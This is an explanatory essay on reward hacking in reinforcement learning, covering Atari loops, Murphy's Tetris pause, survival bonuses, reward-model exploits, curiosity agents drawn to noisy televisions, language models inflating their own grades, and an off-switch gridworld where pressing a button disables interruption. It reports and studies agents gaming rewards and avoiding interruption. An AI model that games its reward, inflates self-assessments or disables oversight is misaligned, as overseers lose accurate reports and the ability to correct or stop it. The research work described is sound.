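An agent that repeats one scoring loop gets six times as many points in a 30-minute Atari game as in a 5-minute one, without playing any better, and earlier researchers had used both time limits. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that several leading algorithms had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all survived until the time limit.

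One proposal is to remove the 30-minute limit on games, or in practice raise it to 100 hours, and end a game early only if the agent goes five minutes without a reward. This rule catches an agent that is stuck because of an emulator fault, but not one in a loop that keeps producing rewards, which could then continue for 200 times as long as under the 30-minute limit. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejects the proposal because agents in games like Kangaroo would circle endlessly. It recommends a 30-minute limit, which also favors agents that score quickly.

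The disagreement is mainly about how to measure agents, because the time limit has little effect on what a typical agent learns to pursue. Toromanoff and colleagues' agents made about 15 decisions per second. At that rate, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward one minute away has about a ten-thousandth of its full weight, so an agent trained this way has no incentive to leave a loop well before the game ends. A time limit reduces the points the agent collects by looping, but the agent keeps looping until the game stops.

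### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In Road Runner, an agent can get stuck because of the order in which it learns. The player controls a bird that eats seed for points while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known trick that deep reinforcement learning agents discover. The agent dies at a precise moment on the first level, which lets it repeat part of that level and earn more points than it would on the second.

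Killing the bird is the better choice only because the agent plays the second level badly, since that level takes a long time to master. Suppose an agent earns 100 points a minute on the repeated stretch of the first level, 40 on the second level as a beginner, and 200 there after long practice. Each early visit to the second level lowers its reward, so training steers it back to the first before it has practiced enough to earn more on the second. Saunders and colleagues call the trick a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in.

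This behavior is partly an exploit and partly incompetence. The agent has found a quirk in the game and times its deaths to use it, which takes some skill. Using the quirk is the agent's best option now, but it wouldn't be if the agent played better.

### Better learning ends some loops and not others

Leike and colleagues distinguish gridworlds that make reward harder to earn from those where the reward itself is faulty, and this distinction also applies here. An agent tends to overcome the first kind of problem as it gets better at earning reward, but getting better does not tend to fix a faulty reward, because the agent gains nothing by correcting it.

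A stronger learner would leave the loops in Seaquest and Road Runner to get more points. The same is probably true of GPT-5-mini's loop on the boat track, since a more capable model earned more than twice the reward on the same grid. In Q*bert, however, a better learner would trigger the bug in all 30 test games instead of eight. Better learning has no predictable effect in Boat Race, because the loop and the laps earn the same reward. In Bank Heist, the effect depends on whether "better" refers to the game's score or to the cut-down reward.

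Loops in which learning got stuck therefore do not support the idle view, that an agent loses interest in the rest of the game once it has secured its reward. An agent that shoots at the bottom of the sea until it suffocates has missed most of the reward, and would change its behaviour if it found more. Support for this view would have to come from agents that have found the best reward available. The trained Boat Race models come closest, with 22 points out of a possible 25, but even they had to keep moving, because an agent that stands still on that track loses a point on every step.

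## Pausing and standing still to avoid a loss

Waiting loses points in Boat Race, but in games where it carries no penalty, an agent that faces a certain loss does better to wait. Murphy's Tetris player did so by pausing the game. Kotaku, a video game news site, describes the player as an AI that sought the highest possible score and paused "to prevent itself from ever losing". The blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* cites the pause as a case of the "Lebowski theorem", a half-joking claim that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function.

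Murphy had not trained the program on rewards, and its game was going terribly. These accounts wrongly suggest that it had learned from reward and was holding on to a good result. The program could pause only because Murphy had pressed the Start button while recording his own play.

### How the program measured progress

In the talk abstract *Learnfun and Playfun*, Murphy describes a system of two programs. One works out what counts as "winning" from a person's play, and the other searches for the button presses that win the most.

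The first program compares snapshots of the console's memory. A single byte is often a poor measure of progress. In Super Mario Bros., for example, the level number climbs from 1 to 4 and drops back to 1 when a new world begins. The program therefore looks for *lexicographic orderings*, lists of bytes that it compares in order, like letters when alphabetizing words. If the world comes first in the list and the level second, world 2, level 1 ranks above world 1, level 4.

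It builds an ordering one byte at a time, choosing each byte at random from those that keep the ordering from ever falling over a set of snapshots. Some sets cover the whole recording, some cover a tenth of it, and some include only every hundredth frame or fewer, so that a brief step backwards around an obstacle does not rule out a useful byte. Each ordering's weight is how far it rose between the start and the end of the recording, or zero if it fell overall.

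This method counts any steadily rising byte as progress, whether it holds the score, a frame counter or the *music cursor*, which marks the current position in the soundtrack. Some of the orderings learned for Tetris rose perfectly smoothly through the entire recording, and Murphy believes they contain frame counters.

The first program also cuts the recorded button presses into ten-frame chunks called *motifs*. The second program strings these motifs together at random to make its 40 possible futures. It can press only what the person pressed, except that it occasionally swaps paired buttons, such as left with right or Start with Select.

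When the program rates a candidate for its next button presses, it adds up only the gains across these futures, so a future in which the numbers fall doesn't reduce the candidate's rating. The falls count only against the futures in which they occur, and the program replaces the worst futures after each round.

### Tetris

Nintendo's Tetris opens with several menus, and Murphy had to press Start to get through them, so Start became one of the motifs. The same button pauses the game once play begins. The program spent its first few seconds entering the menu and backing out to the title screen.

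It then stacked the pieces worse than random play would have, in Murphy's judgement. He suspects that it dropped pieces quickly instead of fitting them together because the few points for placing each piece looked like progress. It never completed a line. Its play improved slightly towards the end, probably because some of the futures it simulated now reached the end of the game. It then paused the game just before the losing piece and left it paused.

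A future in which the game ended presumably offered few gains, if any. To be chosen, a paused future needed only a slightly higher rating, which it would have had if any of the counters kept running. Murphy thinks some did when the program paused Bubble Bobble, but he doesn't say whether any did in Tetris. He also doesn't report how long he left the game paused, or whether a second run ended in the same way. His paper appeared on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, with a note that the work is "100% real".

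The pause came at the last moment, which is the best moment for an agent that can pause at any time. Suppose each of the next five pieces earns 1 point, and the sixth ends the game and loses 10. Pausing immediately earns 0, playing all six pieces earns −5, and playing five and then pausing earns 5. In Murphy's program, the short look-ahead also delayed the pause, because the program could not detect the end of the game until it was at most thirteen seconds away.

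Other automated players have gone much further in the same game. *My quest to see all of Tetris* (Grieser, 2026) describes a project at the software-testing company Antithesis to play through every level until the level counter rolled over from 255 to 0. Using a custom objective function, the project got stuck only at level 160. This suggests that the pause came from Murphy's measure of progress and short search rather than from Tetris itself.

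### When the program waited and when it died

In Bubble Bobble, the program paused only temporarily. It had wasted its earlier lives, and Murphy suggests that it treated dying as a fast way to travel, because the game quickly puts the player back in a corner of the screen. On its last life, it began to pause whenever its prospects were bad. While the monsters stood still, it kept discarding bad futures and generating new ones until it found one good enough to resume play. In Tetris, there was probably no such future to find, because the stack had reached the top of the screen.

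The program did not always avoid losing. In world 1-3 of Super Mario Bros., Mario jumped straight into the first pit. Murphy thinks this may have been the best future available, because dying set Mario back by only one screen and the measure did not include the number of lives. In Pac-Man, the program ran into the ghosts when none of its futures reached the remaining 13 dots. In Hudson's Adventure Island, it sometimes jumped into holes, probably for the same reason as in Super Mario Bros. The trained agents that died on purpose in Road Runner also did so because death set them back only a little.

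The program kept acting even without a reward. In Color a Dinosaur, a colouring game with no score or goal, it coloured two dinosaurs more or less at random. In The Karate Kid, a player wins by reducing the opponent's health, but the program could track only numbers that rise. It still threw punches and kicks, sometimes with no opponent nearby.

Waiting could also count as progress in itself, because the internal counters rose during each wait. The program gave more weight to motifs that seemed to bring progress, so each wait made further waiting more likely. During development, the weight of "press no buttons" sometimes grew until every future consisted of waiting. This is the closest the program came to learning a habit from reward. Murphy ended it by capping the weights and by ignoring them when building some of the futures (5 of the 40 in his final settings).

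Mario got stuck in a similar way in world 1-2. He jumped onto a ledge to collect four coins, then kept jumping against the wall of a dead end until time ran out. The counters kept rising, and a bug that slightly scrolled the screen added to the apparent progress. Murphy first tried a longer search, which didn't help. He then fixed an error that had given weight to orderings that fell during the recording. On the next attempt, Mario took the coins and jumped straight back down.

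### The sign of the reward for each step

Many environments give the agent a fixed positive or negative reward on every step, and whether the agent stalls can depend on the sign of that reward. Suppose an agent can finish a task in 20 steps, which earns a bonus of 10 points and ends the episode. It can also reach a pit in 2 steps, which ends the episode with no bonus, or wait where it is forever. The table gives the return for each choice with γ = 0.99.

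| Reward per step | Wait for ever | Finish the task | Jump into the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | 26.4 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 8.2 | 0 |
| −1 | −100 | −10.0 | −2.0 |

With a reward of +1 per step, the agent does best to wait, because finishing would end these rewards. At any distance from the finish, the bonus would have to exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 points to make finishing better. With −1 per step, the agent does best to jump into the pit, which is the quickest way to end the penalties. It does better to finish the task only if the bonus exceeds about 20 points.

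In a task that never ends, adding the same number to every reward is harmless because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. But when the agent can end the episode, the extra reward counts only while the episode lasts, so it changes the value of staying.

*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, uses this rule as a test. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early will do well on the negative version and badly on the positive one, so running both exposes the bias.

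### Simulated walkers that stand still

Designers often give simulated robots a *survival bonus*, a fixed reward for every step they stay upright. In Humanoid-v1, a widely used test, a simulated human body earns a bonus of 5 points per step. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, point out that a body that stands still for 1,000 steps collects 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. Earlier researchers had counted how many episodes an algorithm needed to reach 2,500 or 5,280 points, and a motionless body passes the lower threshold halfway through an episode.

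Mania and colleagues trained their agents by making small random changes to a simple controller and moving it towards the changes that scored best. With the survival bonus, the method found controllers that made the simulated bodies stand still for all 1,000 steps. The bonus discourages the early falls that come with learning to walk. A humanoid that falls after 200 steps has collected 1,000 points in bonuses, so its movement would have to earn about 4,000 more in those 200 steps to match standing still.

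Mania and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting the bonus during training and restoring it only when measuring results. The best humanoid controllers then averaged more than 11,500 points, over twice what a motionless body can earn, so the standing bodies had missed most of the available reward, like the submarine that stayed at the bottom of the sea in Seaquest. They describe standing still as a likely local optimum but don't report how often it occurred.

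Trained agents can also stall by running out the clock. In an online discussion, DIAMBRA_AIArena, the developer of a platform for training agents on fighting games, described an agent that found a sequence of moves that tricked the scripted opponent until time expired. The agent got no specific reward for this, but the trick increased its total reward. The agent paced back and forth, and it is unclear from the discussion whether standing in place would have worked as well.

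### Survival rewards that nobody intended

An agent can receive a survival bonus even if no designer added one. In *adversarial imitation learning*, the agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward. A second neural network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that each step came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so it earns more by acting like the expert.

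One common formula for the reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, while another, log D, is always negative. When the discriminator cannot tell the agent from the expert, its output D is 0.5, and the agent receives about +0.69 per step with the first formula and −0.69 with the second. Both formulas reward better imitation, but the software typically gives zero reward after the episode ends, so the first formula also favors prolonging the episode and the second favors ending it early.

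*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect in a world with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The discriminator converges to D = 0.5 for the first move and about 0.67 for the second, which gives positive rewards of 0.69 and 1.10. A move from state 2 back to state 1 earns almost no reward, because the expert never makes it.

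With γ = 0.99, copying the expert exactly earns about 1.78. An agent that goes back once before finishing earns about 2.44, because it repeats a rewarded move. If the discriminator stays fixed, further detours raise the total towards 35. The agent earns more by delaying the goal, even though it is rewarded only for resembling an expert who went straight there.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate when an agent gets more reward by delaying than by reaching the goal. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for an expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive R. If it instead alternates between a wrong action and a right one, it receives 0, R, 0, R and so on. With discount factor γ, the discounted return from this loop is γR/(1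 − γ²), which is more than R when γ is above about 0.618 and is about 50R at γ = 0.99.

Experiments confirm that the sign of the reward alone can shape behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and learned nothing from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a hopper that stays upright scores well. A robot arm given the same kind of positive reward failed completely at reaching or pushing blocks as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

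Negative rewards gave the opposite results. In the simpler of Jena and colleagues' grid games, reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode early, and agents given a constant negative reward learned to reach it without demonstrations. In games with other ways to end an episode early, such as opening the wrong door or stepping into lava, agents with negative rewards settled on poor policies, even though their discriminators had learned from an expert.

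To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues had the discriminator also assign a reward to the state after the end of an episode, so that ending an episode as the expert does could earn more than zero. The robot arm then learned its tasks quickly. Jena and colleagues object that the method may not distinguish a successful ending from a failure. They prefer the formula log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when a step looks like the expert's and negative when it doesn't. With an ideal discriminator, the penalties for the wrong moves in a loop cancel the rewards for the right ones, so the agent never earns more by looping than by finishing.

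But Kostrikov and colleagues had already found a weakness in this formula early in training. An agent's first steps are easy to tell from an expert's, so nearly all its rewards are negative, and it often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. The proof by Jena and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it compares policies that can already follow the expert. Jena and colleagues report good results in their grid games, but they ran each setting only three times.

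### Death as a reward of zero

The sign rule also holds for an ideal agent with unlimited intelligence. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable explanation of its experience and chooses the actions with the highest expected return. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. If the probabilities of everything the agent could observe next add up to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that it dies.

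Martin and colleagues prove that death, defined in this way, is worth the same to the agent as a state it can never leave, where the reward is always zero. A game paused forever without reward is such a state. An agent of this kind would therefore prefer a permanent pause to death only if losing carried a penalty or the pause brought some reward, as the running counters may have done for Murphy's program.

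They then consider a version of the agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as another action is worth more than zero. If all its rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. For example, an agent that expects 0.7 points per step does better alive than dead, but if its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, it expects −0.3 per step and does better dead.

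AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one that has a 10 percent chance of killing it on every step. If it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous world falls to about 11 percent, and after 50 steps to about 0.5 percent, even if that world is the real one. But if the danger lies in an action the agent never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, surviving doesn't change its estimate. An agent that stalls to avoid a danger likewise can't find out whether the danger was real.

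Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a safety device, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that designing a safe way for it to destroy itself would be a significant challenge. The grid games with lava and wrong doors illustrate this problem on a small scale, because a negative reward gave the agents a reason to end the episode but no reason to choose the exit their designers wanted.

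## Loops when the reward comes from a learned model or from novelty

In imitation learning, the discriminator that computes the reward is a trained neural network, so the reward is only an estimate and can be wrong in a way that the score in CoastRunners could not. An agent that looks for high reward will tend to find the situations in which the estimate is too high.

An agent that benefits from such errors comes closer to wireheading than the boat did, because its reward comes from a mistake in the reward model. But the agent doesn't alter the model, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, treats fooling a reward model as a kind of exploit rather than as reward tampering.

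Reward hacking and wireheading are hard to distinguish in practice. Africa and Ting mention a robot gripper that moved between the camera and an object, which made it look as if it had grasped the object. They list this as reward hacking, although blocking the camera's view also fits their definition of wireheading.

### How comparisons train a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without giving them a score. Instead, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one in which better things happen. A neural network called the *reward model* learns to predict these choices. It gives every moment a reward and adds up the rewards in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

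P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. With totals of 2 and 1, for example, it predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73 percent of the time. If the person chooses the second, training lowers the rewards the model assigns in the first clip and raises those in the second.

While the agent learns to earn more predicted reward, people compare clips of its latest play, and the reward model learns from their answers. Each Atari game took about 5,500 comparisons, or roughly five hours of human work.

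### Endless volleys in Pong

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on comparisons gathered only at the beginning of training, to test whether fresh comparisons were necessary. A program made these comparisons instead of a person and always chose the clip with the higher game score, so human error cannot explain the results.

In Pong, a player wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent and loses one by missing it. When the reward model was trained only on early comparisons, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to volleys that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues averaged three runs per game but don't report how many ended in such volleys.

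They explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong misses constantly and seldom wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many misses and very few winning shots. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public catalogue of such cases, describes the reward model as "fooled by bouncing the ball back and forth". The model correctly rewarded volleys for avoiding a loss, but it gave too little reward for winning the point.

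The volleys look like a loop, but they work more like stalling, although the agent still has to return every ball.

### Near misses in three Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used nine games to test the effect of stopping the feedback. Their agents first imitated an expert's recorded play, then learned from 6,800 comparisons spread over 50 million steps. In most runs, a program again supplied the comparisons. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

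The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier by giving good guidance from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the return predicted by the reward model rose sharply during training while the game score plummeted. Ibarz and colleagues plot both for one run of each of these games.

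The table lists the error the catalogue reports for each frozen model. For comparison, it gives the average scores of agents trained with continuing feedback and of agents trained on the game's own points.

| Game | What the frozen model rewarded by mistake | Score with continuing feedback | Score when trained on the game's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | Shots that barely miss a spider | 35,000 | 106,000 |
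| Montezuma's Revenge | Moves that seem to lead to grabbing a key | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | Moves that seem to lead to capturing a suspect | 52,000 | 42,500 |

In each game, the agent earned predicted reward for almost succeeding. The spider dies or the key disappears when the agent really succeeds, but a near miss leaves the target in place, so the agent can probably collect the same reward again, as the boat could when its targets came back.

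These errors come from how the reward model learns about timing. Each comparison covers whole clips, which last 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. When the preferred clip shows a player walking up to a key and taking it, the comparison doesn't indicate which of the two actions made the clip better. This does little harm as long as every agent that walks up to the key also takes it. Ibarz and colleagues found that predicted reward generally matched the game score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and they attribute the exploits to this looser match.

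Suppose the key is 20 steps away, and the reward model splits a reward of 1 into 0.6 for approaching the key and 0.4 for taking it. With γ = 0.99, taking the key gives a discounted return of about 0.8. An agent that approaches the key every 20 steps without ever taking it receives 0.6 each time, for a discounted return of about 2.7. A potential-based reward would remove this gain by subtracting reward when the agent backs away.

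### What continued feedback can correct

When feedback continues, a loop is easy to catch because the agent repeats it often. After every 100,000 steps, Ibarz and colleagues drew random clips from the agent's latest play, compared them in pairs and retrained the reward model. Their schedule allowed an average of about 13 pairs, or 26 clips, per round. If the agent spends a fifth of its time on near misses, about five of those clips will show them. A near miss earns no points, so its clip loses to any clip that earns points, and the reward model learns to rate near misses lower.

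The predicted reward still sometimes rose while the score fell, especially when the comparisons contained errors. But Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and they conclude that continued feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games.

Their results were less encouraging in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, even with accurate and continuing feedback. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the agent made up for it by shooting enemies in the time it saved by not surfacing. The comparisons also did not show how much more the agent could earn by rescuing divers, because they record only which clip is better, not by how much. If one clip is worth 10 points, the recorded comparison is the same whether the better clip is worth 11 or 100. The agent averaged about 500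 points, compared with 12,400 for one trained on the game's own points.

Feedback from real people could even create loops. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, which produced "reward pits" that trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes earned more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. More feedback of this kind would only have strengthened these habits.

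Each successful correction took away reward that the agent had been collecting. These agents could not stop the comparisons or alter the reward model, so they had no way to prevent this, though on the protection view an agent would try. Their training also gave them no reason to try, because like the Atari agents described earlier, they gave almost no weight to rewards more than a minute away, and the rounds of feedback were nearly two hours of play apart.

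### Rewards for surprise

An agent can also earn reward for novelty, without a game score or a person's judgement. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. A neural network predicts what the agent will see next from its current view and action. The agent's reward is the squared error of this prediction, so surprising results earn more.

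This reward normally discourages loops because the network keeps learning. An agent that repeats the same moves soon sees only what the network can predict, and gets almost no reward. One version of the agent scored more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, although it was not trained on the points. The agents also avoided dying, because a death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had already seen many times.

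Rewarding prediction error fails when something stays unpredictable forever. Suppose a button displays 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent earns the squared error, 0.25, for every press. Suppose also that the agent earns 1 for its first visit to a new room and half as much for each later visit as for the one before. It can never earn more than 2 in total from visiting the room, and it can get that much by pressing the button eight times.

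### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a three-dimensional maze where the agent had to find a goal. In one version, a wall had a television, and the agent could change the channel to bring up a random image. Agents learned much more slowly than in the same maze without a television, though some still learned to reach the goal with longer training.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, call this "couch-potato" behaviour. Their remedy is to reward only observations that take some effort to reach. The agent stores what it has seen during the episode, and a neural network estimates whether it could have got from any of these stored observations to the present one in a few steps. The estimate C is near 1 if it could and near 0 if it could not, and the agent receives a bonus of

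b = α(β − C)

where α sets the size of the bonus and β decides when it becomes negative. A new television image is only one button press away from the last one, so C is near 1. With β = 0.5, the agent loses about half of α by changing the channel. With β = 1, it gains nothing. Savinov and colleagues prefer the second setting when episodes can vary in length, because the sign of the bonus can bias the agent towards shorter or longer episodes, as with the rewards per step in the grid games.

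Their experiments also produced an unplanned version of the television. In randomly generated mazes where agents could fire a weapon, an agent rewarded for prediction error learned to fire persistently, which created interesting pictures for it to see. The agent with the new bonus explored the mazes instead. It reached the goal at least twice as often when rewards were very rare, and covered at least four times as much ground when there were none.

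Other remedies keep the prediction but change how its errors affect the reward. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses several prediction networks and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. On the random button, they would all learn to predict 0.5, and the reward would disappear. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates how much of the error is unavoidable noise. In small grid worlds without a television, this agent and an ordinary prediction-error agent explored about equally well. Adding a television greatly reduced the number of states the ordinary agent visited but hardly affected the agent that estimated noise.

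Some later methods still have the problem. Random network distillation, a common one, rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly generated network. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that the television brought the highest novelty rewards with both this method and an improved version.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested agents in a four-room maze where one room had a random number attached to it that changed on every step. An agent using random network distillation spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a given goal. But the room didn't trap it, and the noise lowered its success rate by only about 11 percent, compared with 8 percent for the other agent.

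### Models that grade themselves

The agents in the maze had to find a source of surprise before they could exploit it, but Africa and Ting's language models could reward themselves directly in one of the experiment's three conditions. In that condition, the model's reward was the grade it gave its own answer, from 0 to 1. In the second, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In the third, it gave no grade and its reward came from the same outside measure.

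Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds at a time. Besides the news summaries, the tasks included single-digit arithmetic and judging whether film reviews were positive. They measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, but it was already about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so the reward added only about 0.37. Without the second condition, which most of the stories about games lack, the whole 0.92 would have looked like an effect of the reward.

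Part of the remaining 0.55 may come from the outside measure, which compares the words of a summary with a reference text. A sound summary in different words scores low, so a model that grades it highly looks overconfident. The film reviews provide cleaner evidence, because inflation there was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it was not.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks. But no grade can exceed 1, so the tasks that the models did well left less room for inflation. A model that judges 80 percent of reviews correctly can show an inflation of at most 0.20, even if it always gives itself full marks.

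Mistral-7B still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing in this condition, so it is more likely that the model could already do the arithmetic and training did not remove that ability. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was about 0.20 when the outside measure was its reward, about four times as high as when it was not.

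The model could affect its reward only through the grade. Once its average grade was close to 1, it had almost nothing left to gain, so it came closer to having a secure reward than any of the game-playing agents. The training method compares each reward with a running average of recent ones, so as rewards level off near the maximum, the updates shrink towards zero and the model hardly changes. It still could not go idle, because every round required another answer and another grade. It also had nothing to guard against, since nobody tried to correct its grades, and it could not have stopped anyone who did.

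## What these environments left the agents able to do

A small set of moves was only one of the limits on reward-exploiting agents in games, though it is a common explanation for why they did so little harm. An agent that can only steer a boat, for example, cannot stop an engineer from changing the game's scoring. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Actions | Threat to the reward | Access to the score counter or an off switch | Anything to store | End of the episode |
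|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Key presses and mouse movements | None known; the boat scored despite fires and crashes | None known | Nothing reported | Not reported |
| Tetris | Buttons from Murphy's recording, including Start | The end of the game | Start froze the game | Nothing | Game over, which the pause prevented |
| Boat Race | Four moves | None | None | Nothing | 100 steps |
| Q*bert | Joystick moves | Enemies and falls | None, though a bug let ordinary moves run up the score | Extra lives | Last life lost, or time limit |
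| Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye with a frozen reward model | Joystick moves and a button | Dangers in the game, but no corrections to the reward model | None; the agent could fool the reward model but not alter it | A few items, such as keys | Game over, which cost a small penalty |

The access column looks much the same in every row because of how people build simulators. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues point out in *REALab* (2020) that a standard simulator keeps the reward channel separate from the simulated world, so the agent can't interfere with it.

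### Four separate limits

These agents had few actions, but what actions can affect matters more than how many there are. An Atari joystick with one button allows 18 combinations and Boat Race allows four moves, yet the Super Mario bug described earlier could in principle let ordinary button presses control the score. The size of each action also matters. Kumar and colleagues note that one high-level action, such as an instruction to a lower-level controller, can start a long sequence of small ones. Tampering that would otherwise take a rare series of moves may then take a single choice.

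An agent has no reason to guard a reward that nobody can take away. Nobody removed the boat's targets or fixed the bug in Q*bert during a game. In Tetris, however, the end of the game would have hurt the program's results, and the program paused the game.

*Resets and time limits.* Each new episode restores the world, so nothing the agent has built, broken or collected carries over. Resets also limit the loss from an interruption. If someone stops an agent at step 90 of 100, it loses only ten steps of reward.

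Neither agent made long-term plans. Murphy's program looked at most thirteen seconds ahead, and the boat repeated what had earned points in training. An agent that doesn't plan can still learn to protect its reward, but only if it happens to find a way during training.

Boat Race had all four limits, so its loop can't show which of them kept the agent harmless. Finding out requires experiments that relax one limit and leave others in place.

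### More capable agents with the same controls

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage when trained on a faulty reward. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these simulations, trained agents on them, and measured the results with a "true" reward that the agents never received.

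The researchers mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Larger networks generally earned more of the faulty reward. With five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain size, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

The clearest example is a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short travel times for everyone, but rewarded the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp.

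Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 20 metres per second and the average speed is 19, so stopping earns more reward. Over 1,800 metres, every car takes 100 seconds if the last one merges. If it stops, the other 19 take 90 seconds each, but the average journey time is at least 115 seconds if the simulation ends after 600 seconds with the last car still on the ramp.

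This agent did harm by staying idle, because the passengers needed the car to move. An idle agent is harmless only if nobody depends on it. The standstill was also a sign of ability. Mania and colleagues' simulated bodies stood still because they had not found a better way to earn reward, whereas here the smaller networks merged into traffic and the larger ones learned that stopping earned more reward.

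Some Riverraid agents also stalled, after finding a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. Pan and colleagues had rewarded the agents for keeping the plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Otherwise this reward worked well, because larger networks flew better and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

The count of five failures depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. In the COVID-19 simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions early and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward included a political cost that the agent's reward left out. The stopped car is stronger evidence of failure,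 since few people would defend leaving it on the ramp.

Pan and colleagues varied three other aspects of ability, each in one simulation. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. More accurate information about infections lowered the true reward slightly. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the car's acceleration to multiples of a fixed amount. When they made that amount smaller to give the agent finer control, the agent earned about as much of the faulty reward as before, but the true reward fell.

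A car that can adjust its acceleration more precisely can still only speed up and slow down. The agent could not reach the software that averaged the speeds, and nobody tried to correct its reward during a run. The experiments show that greater ability can make a faulty reward more harmful even when the kinds of action available stay the same. They did not test what the same agent would do if it could interfere with its reward or with the people supervising it.

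### Four moves and an off switch

The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues allow a more direct test because the agent has the same moves in different environments. Their off-switch gridworld has the same four moves and 100-step limit as Boat Race, and they trained the same two algorithms on both.

The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal. The direct route passes through a cell that has a 50% chance of holding the agent until the episode ends. A button off the route disables this interruption. The designers wanted the agent to ignore the button, so their hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption.

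If the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour to the button adds 4, an agent that goes straight to the goal earns 43 points half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −28.5. An agent that presses the button first earns 39 every time.

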